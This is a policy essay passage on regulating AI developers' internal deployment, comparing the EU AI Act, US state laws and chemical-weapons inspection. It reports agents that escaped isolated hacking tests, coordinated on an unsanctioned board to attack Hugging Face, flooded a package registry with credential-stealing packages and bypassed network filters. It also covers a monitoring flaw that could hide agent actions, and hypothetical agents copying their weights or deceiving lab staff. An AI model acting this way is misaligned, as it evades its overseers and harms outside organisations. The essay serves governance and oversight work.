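*Internal deployment* means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. He also cites METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, which estimated that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their best public ones.

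The AI Act doesn't name internal deployment, so whether it applies depends on the Act's definitions, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces as amended in July 2026. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", and the words "own use" are the best argument that the Act covers systems a developer uses internally.

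Suppose an American company gives an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in Dublin and San Francisco. On Pistillo's reading, making the agent available in Dublin could count as putting it into service for the company's own use in the EU, even though the company has its headquarters elsewhere. The company could also be a deployer, because it uses the agent under its own authority at an office in the EU. Even if only the San Francisco engineers used the agent, the Act could apply if their colleagues in Dublin used its research findings.

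None of these arguments works if the agent, its users and its output all stay in California. This is a serious limit, because the leading developers are American and Chinese. To avoid the Act, a company could keep its most sensitive research away from its European offices, which might be inconvenient but would hardly stop the research. Pistillo adds that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret "in the Union".

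The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI *system* into service, but it applies to the provider of a general-purpose *model* only when the provider places the model on the market. A system combines a model with things like an interface, tools and permissions. Under recital 97, a provider who builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Nearly any model that is useful for internal research will be part of a system, because a research agent needs computing power and access to the company's code. Kwon and Casper accept this argument too.

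Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support this by listing use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But he doubts that courts would read the phrase so broadly, since it would then mean almost the same as "putting into service".

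Recital 97 also contains an exception that a company's lawyers would probably cite first, though Pistillo quotes it only in a footnote. The duties for models don't apply to "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, provided that the use doesn't affect people's rights. An agent that designs the company's next commercial model looks essential to a product. The company could reply that the agent isn't essential because its engineers would otherwise do the same work more slowly. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but can't override its articles, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give this one.

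### Research and testing before release

The Act excludes systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific ...". Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow, because a general-purpose model that a company uses for research and also sells has more than one purpose. Recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the resulting system reaches the market or enters service.

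Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, to separate scientific research from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a laboratory that trains a small model with a particular fault in order to study it is doing scientific research, while a team that uses AI to get more performance from the company's chips is doing product-oriented research.

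The analogy helps with easy cases, but Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful guide, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still scientific. The purpose of the work can also be unclear. Researchers with no product in mind might discover a new way for models to learn, and their company might then use it to build its next model.

Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, also find the exclusion narrow, but they worry about its effect on ordinary scientists. The exclusion covers scientific research within an institution or with a direct collaborator. Researchers who then publish their model, as major conferences encourage, may lose the exclusion and face the same duties as a company. Whether the Act applies can therefore depend more on who receives a model than on how dangerous it is. A university group could come under the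 Act by sharing a fairly weak model, while a company that keeps a much stronger one to itself can at least argue that it is exempt.

A separate exclusion covers research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt work more loosely, as work done before a system or model "is released on the market". Under that wording, a company could use a model internally for years and remain exempt. The Act's text better supports Pistillo's reading that the exemption ends when the company puts the system into service, even if only its staff use it.

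It can be hard to say when that happens. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which says the company made several versions available for provisional internal use late in training. Staff were using the model while it was still under development, so the Act's sequence of development followed by use doesn't fit this case.

The exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Eduverse's copy of the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check whether the system complies with the Act. If an agent escapes onto the internet from a hacking test that the developer meant to keep inside a simulated network, the test probably doesn't meet that definition. The escape might therefore still count as exempt testing, though the Act requires anyone who carries out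 exempt research to obey other EU law.

### What would change if the Act applied

If courts accepted Pistillo's arguments, the bans in Article 5 would apply to the American company's Dublin office. Managers there would break the ban on emotion recognition at work if they used the unreleased model to infer their employees' moods. Kwon and Casper mention that a company might use an internal system to study its users' emotional responses and social connections to keep them on its platform longer. If the system manipulated European users into decisions that caused them significant harm, the ban on manipulation might cover it. Use bans can therefore apply inside a developer when the particular use is one they prohibit.

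Article 5 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention automated AI research, careless storage of weights or agents that escape from tests, so a ruling that the Act covers internal deployment would not make any of these unlawful under Article 5.

It would matter more for the Act's other duties. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must assess *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as one source of such risks, and Pistillo concludes that signatories would have to evaluate their internal models for that ability. Applying the Act to a developer's research would then depend on model evaluation, which use-based rules are supposed to make unnecessary.

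### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper compare the European rules with two American state laws and a federal bill. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, apply to developers of the most advanced models. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was only a proposal. The comparison dates from January 2026, and some details may have changed since.

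The first gap is in how far the laws cover models used inside the company. Both state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a new model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, which could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on it. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request. But it defines deployment as giving outsiders access, so its ban on deploying without complying would not affect a model kept inside the company.

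The second gap is that companies assess a model at particular moments, while an internal model may change every day. Staff can retrain it on the company's own code, give it new tools or connect it to other models, with no release date at which somebody has to check it. Under both the European code and the state laws, the company largely decides which changes are big enough to matter.

Suppose a company reassesses its model only when a single change raises the model's score on a research test by at least 5 percent, and its engineers raise the score by 1 percent every working day. After 60 working days, about a quarter of a year, the score will be roughly 82 percent higher, but no single change will have triggered a reassessment. The state laws require quarterly reports, so the authority would eventually hear about the model, but only through a summary.

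Kwon and Casper call the third gap an information asymmetry. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model used only inside the company produces none of this evidence. A regulator may have the power to demand records from any company whose model exceeds a threshold, but it needs those records to know which companies they are. American nuclear power stations, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

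The two state laws require companies to report nearly the same things about internal use. They differ mainly in how the state might learn about a developer or a problem.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, and renew every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
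| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for employees responsible for such risks | None |

Officials can use New York's register to see which companies to watch, but not which models those companies run internally. California offers employees a protected way to report a problem, but only if their job involves assessing or managing these risks, so an engineer on another team who saw something alarming might not qualify. Neither law gives officials an independent way to check a company's summaries. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

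These laws do more than Article 5 about the risks of internal use, because they require companies to describe what they are doing and report when something goes wrong. But none of the provisions that Kwon and Casper describe forbids an internal use. A company could report that a model now chooses most of its experiments and continue to let it do so.

The European code has a similar weakness. Kwon and Casper say that for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, because detailed reports on a model are due only when the company places it on the market. But they also accept the argument from recital 97 that building an internal model into an internal system counts as placing the model on the market, in which case the detailed report should be due as well. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a company has an incentive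 to prefer the reading that requires less reporting.

### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, the website that hosts open-weight models, lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

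On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models, including an internal one, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April, so the public may have learned of some breaches about three months after they happened.

The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one run in twelve. The runs tested dangerous abilities, so this rate doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. But a short test could easily miss such actions. If every run were equally likely to include one, someone who looked at only ten runs would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing none.

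None of these incidents seems to have broken an existing ban on a use of AI. Article 5 doesn't mention hacking, and the exclusion for testing before release might have applied anyway. The most relevant proposal was a member state's suggestion to ban AI systems intended for malware attacks on critical infrastructure, but it might not have helped, because nobody intended these models for such attacks. The commitments on nuclear launch and the proposed limits on weapons concern other acts.

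Laws against hacking generally punish people who break in on purpose, and there is no sign in these accounts that the engineers wanted their agents to attack outsiders. A victim might sue a developer for carelessness, and a red line on AI behaviour would cover the break-ins directly.

Legislators could try to cover these dangers with a use ban by forbidding developers to test hacking abilities at all. That would do more harm than good, because developers and governments would know much less about which models are dangerous. It would be more sensible to ban only tests run with any connection to the internet. This narrower ban would cover the developer's actions but not the agent's, and a developer who wrongly believed that a test was isolated might break the ban without knowing.

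In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI took about a week after it ended to connect it with its own agents. Since OpenAI itself needed that long, an outside inspector who watched only what its staff did with their models would probably have noticed nothing. Anthropic disclosed its breaches itself. The British institute, a public body, got its figures from its own tests, which are a form of model evaluation.

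### Removing the routes to harm

Defenders of use bans have a good answer to much of this. To cause a catastrophe, a model has to act on the world, through a laboratory that makes a pathogen, a weapon that fires or a control system that shuts down a power grid. If the law forbids people to connect AI to these things, a model has fewer ways to cause a disaster, even if its developer overlooked a dangerous tendency that arose in training or a thief is running a stolen copy.

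These bans also work against a model that behaves well only in tests, because keeping a missile disconnected from a model protects the missile whether or not the model fooled its testers.

The argument is most convincing when there are few dangerous places and someone responsible guards each of them. For example, some laboratories have machines that can assemble genetic material automatically. The law could require a named employee to check each order before the laboratory accepts it, and hold the laboratory's director responsible. Every order would need that employee's approval, whether it came from an attacker using a chatbot, a stolen model or an agent that had exceeded its instructions. The director would risk losing a licence, and an inspector could compare the approvals with the machines' records.

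How much such bans protect against disaster depends on whether the system looks for another route when one is blocked. Suppose a system could cause a disaster in ten ways and the law blocks nine. If the system happens on one of the ten at random, the bans prevent nine disasters out of ten. If it keeps trying until something works, they may only delay the disaster. Bans may also only delay a persistent human attacker, but people get tired and may fear prison.

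A more basic problem is that a ban on connecting AI to something binds the people who might make the connection, but an agent may make it without them. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without anyone's permission, although they were supposed to be isolated. If an agent broke into a power grid in the same way, the grid's operator might still have obeyed the ban. Her compliance would help if she had physically separated the controls from every outside network. It would help much less if she had relied on a password or a filter, which an agent that is good at hacking might defeat. She can't judge whether that kind of barrier would hold without knowing what agents can do.

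An agent could also get a person to make the connection. It might send the laboratory an order that looks like routine medical research, or pay a contractor to collect a parcel. The employee who approves the order wouldn't know she was dealing with an AI system. Her check may still work if she examines what the laboratory is about to make rather than who ordered it. That would be an ordinary laboratory safety rule, which would also protect against human terrorists. It may be a better rule than a ban on AI, but its success would be little evidence in favour of use bans.

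Some connections are also too useful to forbid. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can change the company's code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. An agent could use these connections to copy itself or tamper with its successor, but they also make it useful for research. A law that removed them would in effect ban automated AI research, and no government has adopted such a ban. Until one does, a company can automate its research without connecting AI to a weapon, a laboratory or a power grid.

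The first harmful act may also occur outside the places that the law protects. For example, an agent that copies its own weights to a rented computer abroad uses only ordinary servers. Every dangerous facility in the world would then need to keep it out, including those in countries that never adopted the ban. A government can keep the agent out of facilities in its own territory, which is worth doing, but a pathogen made elsewhere would still cross its borders.

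## Can development itself be governed by rules about conduct?

A use ban forbids an act that investigators can prove from records and witnesses. Legislators could try the same method inside an AI company, where staff start training runs, connect computers to networks and decide what to build. The table lists four possible rules.

| Rule | Main evidence | Who could see it | Does it require model evaluation? |
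|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system may start or change a training run without a named person's approval | Signed approvals, logs of the computing cluster | Engineers, auditors | Only if the rule exempts harmless changes |
| Nobody may test attack skills on a system connected to the live internet | Cables, network settings, test plans | Staff, contractors, victims of an escape | Not if the rule demands physical separation |
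| Nobody may make a tool for a forbidden purpose | Adverts, training data, messages | Police, customers, informants | Rarely for a dedicated tool; usually for a general one |
| Nobody may develop superintelligence | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Yes, unless the law uses a substitute such as computing power |

### Approving training runs

On a large computing cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips and keeps a log of the jobs. A law could require a named employee to sign every training job, and an auditor could compare the log with the signatures. An unsigned job would be a breach regardless of what the resulting model could do.

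The signature would have to be hard for an AI agent to forge. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to act with their users' full permissions, in a review of the company's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. An agent with those permissions might approve its own training run in an engineer's name. Requiring the engineer to touch a physical key would make this much harder.

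It may also be unclear whether AI has "changed" a run. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. If an engineer starts a run using code that a model wrote last month, both the engineer and the model have contributed to the run. Legislators could avoid the question by requiring approval for every run, whether a person or an AI started it.

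They would then be tempted to exempt small runs. But an agent could make a large change through many small runs, just as a series of small improvements can stay under a threshold for reassessing a model. Adding up all the computing used to develop a model would close this gap, and an accountant could do it. An exemption for changes that don't make a model more dangerous would be much harder to apply, because somebody would have to test the model after each change.

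### Tests with a live connection

A ban on testing a model's hacking skills with a live internet connection would cover the kind of accident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. If the law required physical separation from the internet, an inspector could look for cables, wireless cards and routes through other machines. If it allowed a software barrier, the inspector would also need to know how well the model can hack. But physical separation makes tests less realistic, and developers would first have to copy any software the agents needed onto the isolated network.

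The rule would also have to bind contractors. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models exceeded the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. But a rule limited to tests of attack skills would not cover agents that misbehave during other work, such as one that bypassed a network filter during an OpenAI training run in September.

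Authorities would also need to hear about escapes. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but not about an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and, read literally, may not cover a cyberattack that causes no physical damage.

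California's SB 53 has a similar weakness, because three of its four categories of reportable incident apply only once physical harm has occurred. LawAI recommends that developers report whenever a model circumvents their controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, whether or not anyone is harmed. It prefers to base reporting on observable events like these rather than on a developer's own judgment of how much the risk has grown. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, so they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking for them.

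Another of its proposals would extend American computer crime law to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents. Recklessness depends on what the developer knew about the risk, so a prosecutor would probably ask for the company's own evaluations of the model.

### Tools made for a forbidden purpose

Britain has legislated against developing one kind of AI, defined by its purpose. *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) creates an offence in England and Wales concerning generators of child sexual abuse images. A related provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images. Investigators can act before anyone has made an image.

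The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) says it would take effect on 29 June, but sections of an Act can start on different dates. In late July the official legislation website still marked section 72 as "prospective", which means that a provision has never come into force or that a change has no start date (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). The offence therefore does not seem to have applied by then, and it has no enforcement record.

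The law makes an exception for model evaluation. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers may permit organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing what models can do. DSIT, the British technology ministry, explained in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that developers previously could not lawfully run such tests. It wants AI companies and child protection charities to check whether safeguards work. As under the EU's ban on intimate images, somebody still has to test general image models.

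A similar offence could cover a person who retrains an open-weight model to design pathogens. It would rarely apply to the leading developers, because they don't build their general-purpose models to do this, even if a model turns out to be good at it.

### Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

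That describes a capability, although the proposed ban is on developing it. An investigator could not tell from a list of training runs whether the next model would meet that description, and by the time a test confirmed that it did, the forbidden system would already exist.

Legislators could replace the definition with something easier to observe. They could forbid companies to pursue superintelligence as a goal, but a company could then stop using the word and continue the same work. They could cap the computing used in training, though o1-mini showed in 2024 that a model below such a cap can outperform many above it. A supporter of the ban might accept a cap low enough to stop many harmless models as well. That would be a rule about conduct, and its main drawback would be the loss of those models.

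Lifting the ban would be difficult without evaluation. Scientists could hardly agree that developers knew how to build superintelligence safely unless someone had tested the methods on weaker systems. They would also have to agree on what those tests implied about a stronger system.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a ban on development can work when the material involved also has lawful uses. It has been in force since 1997 and bars its 193 member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. The convention defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

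Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of ballpoint pen ink, but a weapons programme can turn it into mustard gas. Governments must declare plants that handle more than a tonne of it a year, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can visit the larger ones. If a plant has made 100 tonnes, but its invoices account for 90 and its tanks hold 4, the inspectors will ask what happened to the other 6.

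An inspector could audit a computing cluster in a similar way. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If the company's declared training and its service to customers account for 240,000, a fifth of the computing is unexplained. Electricity records would help show whether that capacity was idle. But a company could disguise a training run as customer traffic, and the trained model would be a file small enough to carry out of the building.

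| Part of the convention | Nearest equivalent in AI | What AI still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A ban defined by purpose | The British offence on image generators | A single purpose for a general model |
| Lists of chemicals that need closer control | Proposed lists of reportable incidents | An agreed list of dangerous development work |
| Declarations | Summaries of internal risks sent to California; New York's register of developers | Details of each model and training run |
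| Routine inspections | Outside evaluators whom companies invite | Inspectors with a general right to visit |
| Surprise inspections at another member's request | None | A treaty and an inspectorate |
| Analysis of samples | Model evaluation | A reliable test of how dangerous a model is |

A developer's declarations are only as useful as the assessments behind them. LawAI points out that a developer can limit what California learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly, because it only has to send summaries of the assessments it chooses to make.

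The convention also depends on a reliable test. Inspectors may take samples, and a laboratory can identify sarin with great confidence. AI has no comparable test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that evaluators can learn much from results beyond the specific settings they tested. AI inspectors would therefore lack one of the convention's most useful tools, even if its declarations and inspections were copied.

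Even with that tool, the convention has worked better against declared weapons than hidden ones. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. Members can demand a surprise inspection of one another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

### Who could see inside a developer

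Employees are the most obvious witnesses to a breach of any of these rules. They know who approved a run and whether a test machine had a network cable. But they depend on the company for their jobs, and California's protection covers only employees responsible for the relevant risks.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to evaluators.

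Auditors, which Illinois's SB 315 uses, could check a company's records without relying on an employee to come forward. They are well suited to checking rules about approvals and network connections, because they can compare what a procedure requires with what staff did. A lawsuit can also expose records. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

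Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company and see more than a normal test would show them. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

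OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
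| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |

These assessments mostly concern models and the tests and safeguards applied to them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Enforcing a conduct rule would require that sort of check. Such a check might be simpler than the work the evaluators have agreed to do, since comparing approvals with a log takes less scientific judgment than finding out whether a model is deceptive.

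Evaluators' access falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators cannot read Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships. But an engineer who had seen an unapproved training run might not be among the approved employees.

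Evaluators also can't always publish what they find. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot, which was due to start in early December, includes at least one internal-only model, and that only a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the results on it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was also internal, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. The public might therefore not see a finding about a similar model.

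Still, the terms for outside evaluators have improved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. During the review that summer, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their public summary. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, except over redactions and internal-only models, and it can say publicly which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise reports a right to explain the limits of its work.

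Anthropic's terms vary by evaluator. The company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. An inspector from a regulator wouldn't have to accept such terms.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some development work after their agents attacked outside systems. For two weeks, OpenAI paused some *reinforcement learning*, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

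In September OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses are good evidence that a company can describe a kind of development work precisely enough for its staff to stop doing it. Managers could tell engineers which models count as the "most capable models" by giving them a list of names, without testing the models. The pauses are weaker evidence that a government could impose the same limits, because the companies chose what to stop and when to start again.

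Outsiders also had to trust the companies' statements, because they could see that a product had not appeared but not whether a training run had stopped. A satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. An evaluator inside the company could compare the announced dates with the scheduler's log and with *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that developers save during training. METR will have access to relevant checkpoints from one large run, but its agreed task is to look for misbehaviour, not to confirm a pause.

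### Empty signatures and outdated rules

Critics can object that companies will comply with such rules only on paper. For example, a manager could sign off on 300 training runs in an afternoon without thinking about any of them.

Investigators can respond by testing the procedure as well as reading the records. METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A written description of the monitoring system would probably not have revealed it. An inspector could submit a training run with an obvious fault and see whether the manager approves it. If California adopted LawAI's proposals, its officials could also compel testimony about an incident, and developers would have to keep the evidence for five years. Managers would then have more reason to read what they sign, because they would expect to explain their decisions under oath.

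Such checks require access and skilled people, and companies may fix a fault without anyone confirming the fix. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published their summary.

Another objection is that a rule based on today's workflow will soon be out of date. A rule about starting a training run assumes that training has a start, but if models eventually learn continuously from their work, there may be no separate run for anyone to approve. Kwon and Casper argue that when internal systems can alter one another, no single checkpoint, such as a periodic audit, can capture the combined risk.

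Legislators can reduce this problem by combining a general prohibition with a list that officials can update. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to its lists in 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England. The agents were already illegal as weapons, because the general ban covers any toxic chemical intended for a forbidden purpose. For AI, the general rule might forbid any unapproved change to a model's weights, and a regulator could update the list of what counts as approval.

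Updating the rule would not help the person who approves a training run decide when to refuse. She can check the budget, the network connections and whether the right people have reviewed the code, but she can't tell from these whether the training will teach the model to deceive its developers. If she is supposed to stop runs for that reason, she will need evaluations of earlier versions of the model, and she may have to pause the run to test the model again.
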